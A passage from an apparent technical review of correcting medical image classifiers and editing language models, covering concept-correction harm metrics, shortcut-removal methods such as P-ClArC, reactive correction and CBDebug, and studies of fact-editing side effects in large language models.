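Skirzyński and colleagues found a similar problem on their cartoon robots. The accuracy of an energy-based CBM, which models the image, concepts and label jointly, fell from 86.9% to 83.4% after at most one perfect correction per robot.

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, extend the updating to the extra activations, which most models hold fixed. Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised their model's accuracy from 68.2% to over 90%. The model also did better than a CEM when only a few concepts had been corrected. They then gave the model 500 extra activations instead of 20 and trained it without a term like L_int. Its accuracy hardly changed however many concepts they corrected, so corrections to such a model can do little good or harm.

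### A penalty on harmful steps

Verghese and colleagues' own remedy is to penalize harmful steps during training. For each batch of images, the computer picks a random set of concepts S to correct, then one more concept i, and adds the penalty

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ(S and i corrected) − ℓ(S corrected)) ]

where ℓ is the loss on one image. In the X-ray example, correcting the line first costs 1.23 nats, and correcting the vessels afterwards costs nothing. Correcting the vessels first costs nothing, but correcting the line afterwards costs about 0.40, because the loss rises from 0.08 back to 0.47. The penalty therefore also charges for a true correction that merely removes confidence the model had gained by mistake. It can't change the concept predictions directly, so training has to lower it by changing the extra activations and the predictor.

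On the bird data, adding this penalty to L_int reduced the share of harmful paths from 91.2% to 51.4% and the average largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004 nats. Accuracy before correction barely changed, from 78.21% to 78.11%. Verghese and colleagues note that they corrected concepts in random order, whereas a doctor would choose which to check.

### Less harm is not always more help

A model can also do less harm by responding less to every correction. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, propose an audit that detects this. For each correction, they record how much the loss changes. Their harm is the average of the increases, counting every decrease as zero, and the useful gain is the average of the decreases, counting every increase as zero. This differs from Verghese and colleagues' measure, in which improvements on some images can cancel out damage to others.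 By simple arithmetic,

loss after = loss before + harm − useful gain

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.70 nats on four patients, and correcting one concept for each patient changes their losses by −0.6, −0.2, +0.1 and +0.3. The useful gain is (0.6 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.20, and the harm is (0.1 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.10. The intervenability is the useful gain minus the harm, or 0.10, so the average loss falls to 0.60.

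A muted model whose loss changes are half as large halves both the harm and the help, so its loss after correction is 0.65. Someone who chose between the two models by harm alone would pick the muted one and get worse answers.

Another model can look better because it starts from worse predictions. Suppose its corrected predictions are as good as the original model's, but its loss before correction is 0.1 nats higher for every patient. The changes are then −0.7, −0.3, 0 and +0.2:

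| Model | Loss before | Harm | Useful gain | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Muted response | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Worse start | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The model with worse uncorrected answers scores better than the original on both harm and useful gain, even though its corrected answers are no better. Anyone comparing two models therefore also needs their losses before and after correction.

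The audit makes two further comparisons to find out why harm fell. One gives both models the same starting prediction. It measures how much a correction changes each model's score, such as the 1.35 for the emergency patient's lung edge, and adds each change to the same starting score, taken from one of the models. Any difference between the results then comes only from how the models respond to the correction.

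The other comparison multiplies an ordinary model's response by a constant, chosen on separate data so that the model does as much harm there as one trained to avoid harm. If the ordinary model does as well as the other with a smaller response, that training did little more than shrink the response.

### Breast ultrasound

Lai and colleagues tested models that predict six features of a breast lump, such as its shape and margin, from an ultrasound image and then predict whether the lump is malignant. They compared two ways of training the models to work with corrected features. Mean-case training minimizes the average loss over different combinations of corrected features, and worst-case training minimizes the loss for the combination where it is highest.

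The study trained models on each of the seven possible combinations of three image collections and tested them on each collection separately, which gives 21 comparisons. For every image, it tried all 62 ways of correcting some but not all of the six features. Both kinds of model started from the mean-case model's predictions.

Worst-case training did less harm in all 21 comparisons, but it always lost more useful gain than it removed harm, so the loss after correction was higher every time. The table shows the effect of worst-case training, in nats, for models trained and tested on the same single collection:

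| Collection | Reduction in harm | Reduction in useful gain | Increase in loss after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital images | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| BUSI647 (public) | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA (public) | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

Choosing models for low harm had the same drawback. After two corrections per image on BUS-BRA, the model chosen for low harm changed fewer right answers to wrong ones than the model chosen for low loss, a difference of 0.7% of all cases. But it also changed fewer wrong answers to right ones, a difference of 2.6% of all cases.

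The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies. They also compare how models respond to corrections from a borrowed set of starting predictions, whereas a hospital would install a complete model. Before any corrections, the models given worst-case training ranked patients slightly better when trained and tested on the same collection, with an AUROC of 0.728 against 0.714 on BUS-BRA. When each model started from its own predictions, the results were mixed. In one BUS-BRA test with matched harm, worst-case training did better when both models started from the worst-case model's predictions.

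The models were also poor at recognizing the features. On BUS-BRA, they did worse on every feature than always guessing the most common value. For the margin, they were right 27% of the time, while constant guessing would have been right 60%. Worst-case training led to higher loss after correction than mean-case training on images where the mean-case model got at most two thirds of the features right. On the other images there was no clear difference, so the result may not hold for a model that predicts the features well.

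The only independent test used 146 held-out patients. With the responses scaled to equal harm on other data, worst-case training raised the loss after correction by 0.008 nats, but the 95% interval ran from −0.001 to +0.021, so the true difference could be zero. All the images were retrospective, and the corrections were values experts had already recorded. Nobody has yet shown what happens when doctors choose which features to correct during live work, or whether these differences in loss affect patients.

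### Re-examining the bird result

Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment with 80 newly generated concept lists. The penalty again reduced the share of harmful paths, this time by 39.5 percentage points. For every list, it lowered the largest partial harm but raised the loss before, during and after correction.

Without recalibration, the penalty raised the loss by 0.0111 nats before any correction and by 0.0069 nats at the points of greatest harm. Harm is measured relative to each model's own loss before correction, so it appeared to fall by 0.0042 nats even though the predictions were worse at both points. After recalibration, the loss was still about 0.005 nats higher with the penalty, and almost all of that difference was present before any correction. The difference is less than 1% of the total loss, so the penalty did little damage, but the lower harm did not mean better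 corrected answers.

When Lai and colleagues fixed the starting predictions and trained only the response to corrections, the penalized response kept 8.5% of the harm from single corrections and 9.3% of the useful gain. In the fully trained models, shrinking the unpenalized model's response to about an eighth of its size matched the penalized model's largest harm from partial corrections. The shrunken model also had a lower loss than the penalized model before, during and after correction.

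One possible reason is that the penalty applies to every image whose loss rises, even if the correction helps on average. Of the penalties that remained after training, 83% came from steps that lowered the average loss. A model can avoid these penalties by responding less to corrections, but it then loses their benefit too.

Of the penalized model's orders, 45% were harmful paths, compared with 61% for the shrunken model, so the penalty did more than weaken the response. A weaker penalty may be a reasonable compromise. At 3% of the original strength, it gave 28% of the reduction in harm with no detectable change in the loss after partial correction.

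Lai and colleagues also tried training on the ordinary prediction loss after partial corrections. This didn't reduce harm, but it lowered that loss by 0.005 to 0.007 nats. On this evidence, someone who wants better answers after a few corrections should train for that directly.

### What to measure before allowing corrections

The hospital should start by recording the corrections its own doctors make on past X-rays, including their mistakes and the order in which they work. It can then replay them through the model on patients whose diagnoses it knows, without showing the results to anyone treating a patient. The test should report:

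1. The loss before correction, the harm, the useful gain and the loss after correction, after one, two and three corrections as well as after all of them.
2. How many wrong answers the corrections fix and how many right ones they break, using the probability at which the hospital would actually order a scan or treat.
3. The same figures for each concept, for patients without drains, and for cases where the model predicts concepts badly.
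4. The largest increases in loss for individual patients, which an average can hide.

The second item needs counts as well as percentages, as the automatic edits to bird photographs showed. Shi and colleagues tried the same kind of edit on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. For every 1,000 photographs, it corrected about 75 wrong answers and made about 22 right answers wrong.

Using real corrections matters because a model that responds strongly to true values also responds strongly to false ones. On CUB, Huang and colleagues found that a model that gained more accuracy than a CEM did from true concept values also lost more than the CEM when every value was wrong. If doctors often misread a finding, a model that responds weakly to their corrections of it may be safer.

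When comparing two models, the hospital should replay the same corrections through both, each from its own starting point, and choose the one with the lower loss after correction. Starting both models from the same point and rescaling their responses can then help explain the difference.

The test can also reveal pairs of concepts that are dangerous to correct separately, like the line and the vessels. The software could prompt the doctor to check both before it shows a new answer. The hospital should decide before the test how much improvement it requires and how many broken answers it will accept. If the corrected answers are no better than the model's original ones, or worse than the doctor's own diagnoses, the hospital should leave the concept controls off and let doctors override the final answer instead.

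## Repairing a classifier for all future cases

Overrides and concept corrections do not stop a network from repeating a mistake. For this reason, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) argue in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* that a model that has learned a shortcut needs repair.

### When repeated corrections point to a fault

The errors behind a set of overrides may have no common cause. Suppose the hospital checks 200 patients with confirmed collapsed lungs and finds that the network missed 24 of them, or 12%. It missed 16 of the 40 patients without a drain and 8 of the 160 with one. At the overall rate it would have missed about 5 of the 40, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The hospital can calculate these rates only if the check includes patients for whom nobody overrode the network's answer.

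The drain may still not be the cause, since collapsed lungs without drains might be smaller and harder to see. To find out, engineers can digitally erase the drain from some X-rays and see whether the network's score falls. If the score barely changes, training on more small collapses would probably help more than a repair aimed at drains.

In a model with concepts, the doctors' corrections help locate the fault. If doctors keep changing "visible lung edge" to present and the answer then comes out right, the model is bad at detecting the edge. If the answer stays wrong after an accurate correction, the readout probably gives the edge too little weight.

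Most repairs also require someone to label which images contain the shortcut. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) reduce this work in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. They start with a few images labelled as containing the shortcut and find the direction in the activations that separates these from the others. The computer ranks the remaining images along that direction, people check the highest-ranked ones, and the process repeats with the new labels. On chest X-rays, such a ranking separated images with pacemakers from the rest with an AUROC of up to 0.98.

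If nobody knows what the shortcut is, a computer can group images by which parts influenced the classifier's answer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tried this on nine image-classification tasks and got usable labels for only five. Some of those five took so much tuning that Delzer and Bender doubted whether someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have found it.

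### Rewriting a rule in the weights

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, showed that a single altered photograph can be enough for a repair. Their method, adapted from one for image generators, treats a layer as a memory. The activations entering the layer at some spot in the image are the key k, and the activations leaving it are the value v. In the simplest case v = Wk, where W holds the layer's weights. To make a network treat a snowy road like an ordinary one, an engineer takes three steps:

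1. Mark the road in one photograph, and make a copy in which snow covers it.
2. Record the key k* that the snowy road produces just before the chosen layer, and the value v* that the ordinary road produces just after it.
3. Change W so that k* now produces v*.

Many changes to W would do this, so the method looks for one that disturbs other keys as little as possible. For a simple linear layer and one key, it is

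W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C summarizes the keys that the layer usually receives. The output for any other key k moves by a fraction of the full change, namely k*ᵀC⁻¹k divided by k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. Suppose k* is (1, 1) and another concept has the key (2, 0). If the method ignored the usual keys and treated C as the identity matrix, the fraction would be 1, so the other concept's output would change as much as the snow's. If C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal because the first number is usually large, the fraction falls to 0.4. The edit's effect on the other concept is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

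Santurkar and colleagues tested this on a network trained on ImageNet, using one photograph of a police van with snow pasted over the road. The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow, while ordinary further training on the same photograph did not. To check for side effects, they measured accuracy on 246 ImageNet test images that contain snow, such as pictures of skis. It fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, which is three fewer images classified correctly.

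Their other test used CLIP, the model that matches images with phrases. The model classified household objects as iPods if someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on them. Again using one image, they edited the model to map the written word to a blank area, which fixed every such error. Further training could also fix many of them, but it typically lowered accuracy elsewhere, such as on pictures of real iPods.

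On a larger set of automatically altered photographs, Santurkar and colleagues edited classifiers using three examples from one class. The edits often reduced errors on other classes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas further training usually caused more errors on those classes than it fixed. The researchers considered only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points.

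The method needs very little data and no class labels, but the person making the edit must be right that the network should always treat the two things alike. Santurkar and colleagues warn that the snow edit would be a mistake if some classes can't be recognized without snow. Similarly, an edit that made a network ignore drains would be a mistake if the network also has to check whether the drain is in the right place.

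### Removing a shortcut direction

Engineers can also leave the weights alone and add a step that removes the shortcut from the activations. They collect images with and without a drain, all with the same diagnosis so that the difference doesn't include signs of disease, and calculate the direction v that represents the drain. For every new image, the added step replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − v [v · (a − m)]

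where v has length 1 and m is the average of the activations for images without a drain. Afterwards every image has the same amount of "drain" as the average image without one. Researchers call this method P-ClArC. It requires labels for the drain on a sample of images, and no training.

As with the edits that correct a single concept, the direction may include more than the concept it is meant to represent. Suppose the activations are two numbers, the first for the drain and the second for the lung's edge, and the score is the first number plus twice the second, minus 1.5. The engineers estimate the drain direction as (0.8, 0.6), which wrongly includes some of the edge, and m is (0, 0). A patient with a collapsed lung, a visible edge and no drain has activations of (0, 1), a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. The added step changes the activations to (−0.48, 0.64), which lowers the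 score to −0.70 and the probability to 0.33, so the repaired network misses the collapsed lung.

In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found this kind of damage in networks that classify skin lesions. The direction for "light reflection" also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis. Removing the directions for reflections, band-aids and skin markers from every image lowered accuracy on images that contained none of these, from 83.3% to 61.0% in one network, from 79.5% to 63.8% in another and from 85.3% to 51.5% in a third.

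Their remedy, reactive correction, removes a direction only if the image meets a condition. The condition may be that a detector finds the artifact, that the network has predicted a class associated with it, or both. Requiring both brought accuracy on the unaffected images back to 83.0%, 79.2% and 84.4%. Reactive correction can also treat a feature as a shortcut for one class and as evidence for another. For example, a network that uses the stripes of a hurdle to recognize horses should still use stripes to recognize zebras.

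Reactive correction limits the damage mainly by skipping most images, but it can still remove useful information from the images it corrects. In the third network, reactive correction reduced accuracy on images containing an artifact from 83.9% to 58.9%, about as much as correcting every image did. Reactive correction can also fail to activate when it is needed. When Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every test image, the second network's accuracy was 20.1% without correction, 56.8% with the direction removed for every image, and only 27.4% when the step required both conditions.

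Neither version would help the emergency patient. Removing the drain direction makes X-rays with drains look like X-rays without them, which lowers scores that a drain had inflated. But the emergency patient has no drain, so the score would stay too low. After removing the direction, engineers would also have to retrain the later layers to rely on the lung. Delzer and Bender did this in their experiments and kept the earlier layers fixed, because otherwise the network could learn to represent the shortcut along a different direction.

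### Deleting concepts and carrying the change back

In a concept bottleneck model, an expert can delete a concept such as "beach" from a bird classifier by setting its weight to zero. Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why this may not be enough. The remaining concepts may still carry information about the background, and a model that relied heavily on the background may have learned little else. Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model after the deletion:

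1. An expert marks the unwanted concepts.
2. The model scores every training image for those concepts, so nobody has to label the images.
3. The computer gives more weight to images that go against the shortcut and less to images that fit it.
4. It mixes pictures of unwanted concepts into images that fit the shortcut, such as bamboo into a photograph of a water bird on water, and keeps the original label.
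5. The model trains on the result.

To find the weights, the computer makes a copy of the data with the labels shuffled, which breaks any link between the unwanted concepts and the labels. It then trains a small classifier to tell shuffled cases from real ones. If this classifier gives a case a probability η of being shuffled, that case's weight is η / (1 − η).

Suppose half of the hospital's 800 training X-rays show a drain. A collapsed lung appears in three quarters of the X-rays with a drain and one quarter of those without. The real data contain 100 collapsed lungs without a drain, while shuffled data would contain about 200. An ideal classifier would give these cases an η of 2/3, and therefore a weight of 2. The 300 collapsed lungs with a drain would get a weight of 2/3. Each group now counts as 200 cases, so the drain no longer predicts the diagnosis.

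Six people tested the method on Waterbirds, a set of images in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The worst group is the combination of bird and background on which the model does worst. For a post hoc CBM with a short list of concepts, the average results were:

| Repair | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 25.8% |
| Delete the concepts | 61.2% | 13.9% |
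| Delete, then retrain normally | 66.9% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 73.6% | 51.9% |

Results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for CBDebug's worst-group accuracy. On another kind of model with over 100 concepts, deletion alone helped slightly, and CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 79.4%.

CBDebug can also lower average accuracy. On portraits of celebrities, where a language model picked the concepts to delete, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3% while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. A hospital would also have to retest concept corrections after such a repair, since constraining a single weight removed most of their benefit in the robot experiment.

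*Intervening in Black Box* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to networks without a concept layer. Its method, CBM-HNMU, picks out classes that the network often confuses and trains a small concept model to imitate the network on those classes. A language model writes the concepts, and CLIP links them to the images. The method then automatically deletes the concepts that contributed most to errors on a labelled validation set. Finally, it trains the original network to match the edited concept model on the confused classes and the network's own earlier answers on the others.

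One network had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea because the centers of the two flowers look alike. After the repair, it relied less on the flower's center and classified the photograph correctly. Across the tests, accuracy rose by only 0.17 to 2.64 percentage points, but the repair required no expert.

In six comparisons, deleting random concepts gave about 40% of the gain that Xiong and colleagues got from deleting the harmful ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training on validation images, which is part of the procedure whichever concepts the computer deletes. The method also worked much worse when used to repair all the classes at once.

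### Retraining the last layer or penalizing a feature

If a network's activations already represent the lung's edge but its last layer relies more on the drain, engineers can keep the earlier layers and retrain only the last one. The small retraining set has equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and diagnosis, so the drain no longer predicts the diagnosis. This method, called Deep Feature Reweighting, is fast and requires drain labels only for that set. It can't help if the earlier layers never learned to detect the edge.

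Another approach is to penalize the network for relying on the drain. Someone can mark the drain's location in each training image, and training then penalizes the network if small changes to those pixels would change the answer. Alternatively, engineers can find the drain direction v in the activations, which requires only a yes-or-no label per image, and minimize

label loss + λ (v · ∇s)²

Here ∇s describes how the score s changes with small changes in the activations, so v · ∇s is how s changes when "drain" increases slightly. If λ is too small, the penalty has no effect. If it is too large, the network also loses useful features that overlap with "drain".

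Pahde and colleagues compared these penalties with direction removal on skin photographs, endoscopy images, chest X-rays and heart recordings. For the X-rays, they brightened some of the training images that showed an enlarged heart, so that brightness became a shortcut. They then tested the networks on unaltered X-rays and on a set in which they had brightened images of both sick and healthy patients. The table shows accuracy for ResNet50, an older design built from small image filters, and for a vision transformer, a newer design:

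| Repair | ResNet50, unaltered | ResNet50, brightened | Transformer, unaltered | Transformer, brightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 44% | 80% | 25% |
| Penalty on the direction | 82% | 79% | 80% | 31% |
| Direction removed everywhere | 72% | 76% | 80% | 32% |
| Direction removed reactively | 81% | 76% | 80% | 32% |

On ResNet50, the penalty almost eliminated the fault without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. No method in the table worked well on the transformer. Pahde and colleagues also measured how sensitive the transformer's answers were to the shortcut direction. The penalty reduced this sensitivity to zero, but accuracy on brightened images barely improved. A hospital shouldn't accept such a measurement as proof of a repair without also testing the classifier's answers.

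Marking pixels wasn't possible for brightness, which affects the whole image. On skin photographs with a black circle like the edge of a microscope's view, marking pixels helped the transformer more than the other repairs did, raising accuracy from 27% to 59%. On images without the circle, accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. The researchers had added these artifacts themselves and knew their exact locations, so a hospital with imperfect labels should expect smaller gains.

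### Repairs with very few counterexamples

A hospital may have only a handful of images of collapsed lungs without drains. Delzer and Bender recreated this scarcity with 1,000 images per task. The 800 training images included only eight of each of the rarest combinations of class and shortcut. They also used a real set of about 1,500 microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which a follicle's size is a shortcut for its stage of growth. The other tasks included tissue slides from two hospitals whose stains differ in color.

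One of the repairs they tested, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, generates its own counterexamples. A generative model alters each image just enough to change the network's answer. An expert then checks whether the correct answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the network relied on something irrelevant, and the altered image is added to the training data with its original label.

Averaging their results over all nine tasks gives these accuracies:

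| Repair | Average of the groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Training that favors the group with the highest loss | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| Direction removed, later layers retrained | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| Penalty on the direction | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Generated counterexamples | 84.1% | 63.4% |

The comparison put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. The method usually uses images that the network hasn't trained on, but here it had to reuse training images, and only 32 of them on most tasks. With 372 follicle images, it raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to the 83.9% reached with generated counterexamples. Generated counterexamples had an advantage because the "expert" was another network trained on data without the shortcut. A hospital would need a doctor to check the altered images and a generative model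 good enough to produce realistic X-rays.

No repair method was best in every test. On one version of the tissue slides, generated counterexamples left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while last-layer retraining improved both.

### When one shortcut replaces another

A network may have learned several shortcuts, and a repair that removes one can make it rely more on the others. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) attributes this finding to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023). Bareeva and colleagues cite the 2023 study to warn that retraining can worsen shortcuts nobody has labelled.

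Reweighting training data to make one shortcut useless can make another more useful. Suppose a hospital's emergency department prints a marker on its X-rays. In the hospital's training set, the marker appears on 80% of the 100 images that show a collapsed lung without a drain, and on 20% of all other images. Of the 220 marked images, 140 (64%) show a collapsed lung. Reweighting the images so that the drain no longer helps predict a collapsed lung doubles the influence of collapsed lungs without a drain, the group in which the marker is common. In the reweighted data, a marked image has a 71% chance of showing a collapsed lung.

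Enouen and Galhotra saw one shortcut replace another in the Waterbirds test. Before the repair, the concepts that counted most toward "land bird" included "forest" and "tree". After users deleted the background concepts and the model was retrained normally on the same images, "bamboo" replaced them. With CBDebug, the top concepts were all features of the birds themselves. But CBDebug works only against concepts that someone has flagged, and the hospital's marker might not be among them. Engineers should therefore test for every other shortcut they can think of before and after a repair, for example by adding and erasing the marker.

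### Counting the answers a repair breaks

Comparing accuracy before and after a repair gives only the net change. To find the answers it broke, engineers have to run both versions of the network on the same patients and sort the results into four groups:

| | Right after repair | Wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before repair | 840 | 40 |
| Wrong before repair | 60 | 60 |

In this example, accuracy rose from 88% to 90%, but the repair broke 40 correct answers while fixing 60 wrong ones. Only these 100 changed answers help show whether the network improved. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, the difference between their counts would have a standard deviation of √100, or 10. The actual difference is 20, which is only just large enough to distinguish the improvement from chance.

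The three images lost in the snow test match the difference between the two accuracies, but that difference would also be three if an edit had broken ten images and fixed seven. Counting only the fixed answers can also mislead. Xiong and colleagues report that their repair corrected 34 flower photographs for one network, but the benefit depends on how many others it broke.

The hospital should make this table separately for patients with and without drains, and for collapsed and healthy lungs. In one of Delzer and Bender's tasks, training that favored the worst-off group raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 56.3% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 4.8%.

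The accuracy gap between groups can shrink even when accuracy falls in both. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes a skin-lesion classifier that used colored patches as a shortcut. Further training with 20 cleaned images raised overall accuracy from 79.0% to 80.5% and reduced the gap between images with and without patches from 26 points to 11.5. But accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.5% on images with patches and from 61.5% to 53.0% on images without them.

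Small groups make these counts unreliable. Delzer and Bender had two validation images for each of the rarest groups, so measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and they concluded that they could not reliably choose between repaired models. If a repair breaks none of 30 answers, the true rate of broken answers could still be as high as 10%. Further training of any kind also changes some answers, so engineers should compare the repaired network with a copy that had the same extra training without the repair. Pahde and colleagues used such a copy as their baseline.

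### When to retrain from the start

Full retraining is better if the network never learned the feature it should use. No change to the readout can make the network rely on a lung edge that its activations don't represent. Retraining is also better if the network has many faults. When Bareeva and colleagues removed ten shortcut directions at once from a network that classified computer-drawn birds, its accuracy on images without shortcuts fell from 93.3% to 3.6%. Reactive correction restored the accuracy, but a hospital using it this way would have to maintain ten detectors.

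The disadvantages of retraining are its cost and the need for the whole training set. The hospital also can no longer rely on what it knew about the old network's errors, so it has to test the retrained network from scratch.

Retraining fails if the data still contain the shortcut. Adding a few counterexamples may not be enough, because the network can memorize them. In one of Delzer and Bender's tasks, the network had to judge the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness almost always matched the square's. The network classified every training image correctly, including the 16 in which the two didn't match. Its accuracy was 97.5% on the validation images, which contained the same shortcut, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 1.8%.

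*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) concludes that neither larger scale nor training without labels inherently removes a classifier's reliance on shortcuts.

Before retraining, the hospital should therefore collect many more X-rays that show a drain without a collapsed lung, or a collapsed lung without a drain. It should keep some of these X-rays out of training and use that subset to choose between the retrained networks.

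## Edits to language models and their side effects

The hospital can test a repaired X-ray classifier on each group of patients it expects to see, because the classifier answers only one question. A language model, however, uses the same weights to produce discharge letters, translations, drug information and answers to staff. A correction meant for one of these tasks changes weights that the others also use, and nobody can test every request that people might type.

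### Changing a single fact

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" The right answer is Horacio Coppola. Retraining the model to fix this would be very expensive, so engineers may edit a small part of its weights instead. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, describe the usual procedure:

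1. Find the token and the layer where changing the activations does most to change the answer. The token is often the last one in the subject's name, here "Stern".
2. Treat the layer's weights W as a memory of keys and values, as in the snow edit to the image classifier. Record the key k at that token, and find a value m that would lead the model to the new answer.
3. Find the change in the weights, Δ, that minimizes

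Σ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum covers the facts to change. The second covers a sample of other keys, usually taken from Wikipedia text, and penalizes any change in their values. If the columns of K and M are the keys and values of the edited facts, and the columns of K₀ are the other keys, the solution is

Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ (KKᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose each key and value is a single number. The edited fact has a key of 1, and its value should rise from 0 to 1. Another fact has a key of 0.5. The formula gives Δ = 1 / (1 + 0.25λ). With λ = 1, the edited value reaches 0.8 and the other fact's value moves by 0.4. With λ = 4, the other value moves by only 0.25, but the edited value reaches only 0.5. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, so an edit can change one fact without disturbing a few others, but a model holds far more facts than that.

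### Four tests of an edit

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines the four properties by which researchers usually judge an edit. The paper's test set includes the question about Grete Stern.

- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit.
- **Generalization:** it also gives the new answer when someone rewords the question, as in "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
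- **Locality:** its answers to unrelated questions stay the same, such as when builders put up a clock tower in London.
- **Portability:** it can reason from the new fact, for example to say where Stern's husband was born.

None of these tests checks whether the model can still summarize a document or do arithmetic. In 2024, two studies found that edits could destroy such abilities.

### Early edits that broke models

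In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied four editing methods to three models and tested the edited models on eight tasks, including reasoning, summarization and dialogue. Scores tended to fall as edits accumulated. In the worst case, a single edit that changed less than 1% of the weights lowered LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task. Gu and colleagues concluded that the methods changed the weights too much and overfitted the models to the new facts. They reduced the damage by discarding all but the largest relative changes in the weights, while preserving over 94% of the editing performance.

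Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, used ROME, a leading method at the time, to edit one fact in GPT-J, another open model, to say that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter. Afterwards the model could no longer write coherent text. To find more such cases with less computation, they measured perplexity on ordinary text, which is e raised to the average log loss per token. GPT-J normally scored about 50, and they counted anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Single ROME edits from one standard test set caused 85 collapses in GPT-J, 77 in GPT-2 XL and 21 in Llama 2.

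In a sequence of 107 of these troublesome edits, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within the first 60. By contrast, 107 ordinary edits with ROME barely affected Llama 2. The risk of collapse therefore depended on which facts were edited as well as on the method, and an average over ordinary edits would have hidden it.

The usual locality test could miss a model's collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL got a perfect locality score even though it raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275. Another edit failed the test even though perplexity stayed at 68.

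### What newer methods have improved

A 2025 study by Yang and colleagues tested model editing more realistically. They edited Llama 2 to correct its answers to questions it had got wrong, then asked those questions in the ordinary way. Six editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier research had reported about 96%.

Two testing habits explain most of the gap. Testers gave the model the correct beginning of each answer before asking for the next token (teacher forcing), and they cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When asked a confused question about when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The old test would have kept only "April 1st" and marked it correct.

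After 1,000 edits in sequence, the average success rate in the realistic test fell to about 10%. The best method, a restricted form of further training, reached about 40%, but it also damaged many unrelated answers.

Newer methods keep working over much longer sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B. Two older methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, ended with scores of zero on both the edited facts and unrelated ones. The paper's own method, StableEdit, scored 87% on the edited facts and 83% on reworded questions on one of the test sets. With StableEdit, Llama 3's performance on five general language tasks stayed close to the original through 30,000 edits. After 500,000 edits, the method still scored between 71% and 75% on the new facts in three models.

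The improvement comes mostly from normalizing each edit. An edit starts from a gradient, which gives the direction in which the layer's output should move. The method keeps a running average of these gradients and of their spread. It subtracts the average from each new gradient and divides the result by the spread. Subtracting the average removes the part that all the edits have in common, which would otherwise add up. If every edit moved one activation by 0.01 in the same direction, 20,000 edits would move it by 200. On one set of new facts, StableEdit scored 78.9% with normalization and 39.1% without it, the same as the unedited model.

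These scores are not comparable with the 38.5% from the realistic test. Mistral scored 44% on one set of "new" answers before any edits, so the measure probably gives credit for partial matches. After 20,000 edits, Llama 3's locality score, which is measured on unrelated questions, rose from 39% to 48%. Editing can't make a model more like the original, so this score must measure agreement with reference answers rather than how little the model has changed.

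Liu and colleagues found the same flaw in other locality tests. In a sample of 2,000 questions, only about a third of the reference answers matched Llama 3's answers before any edit. They recommend comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit, which requires no reference answers and detects small changes.

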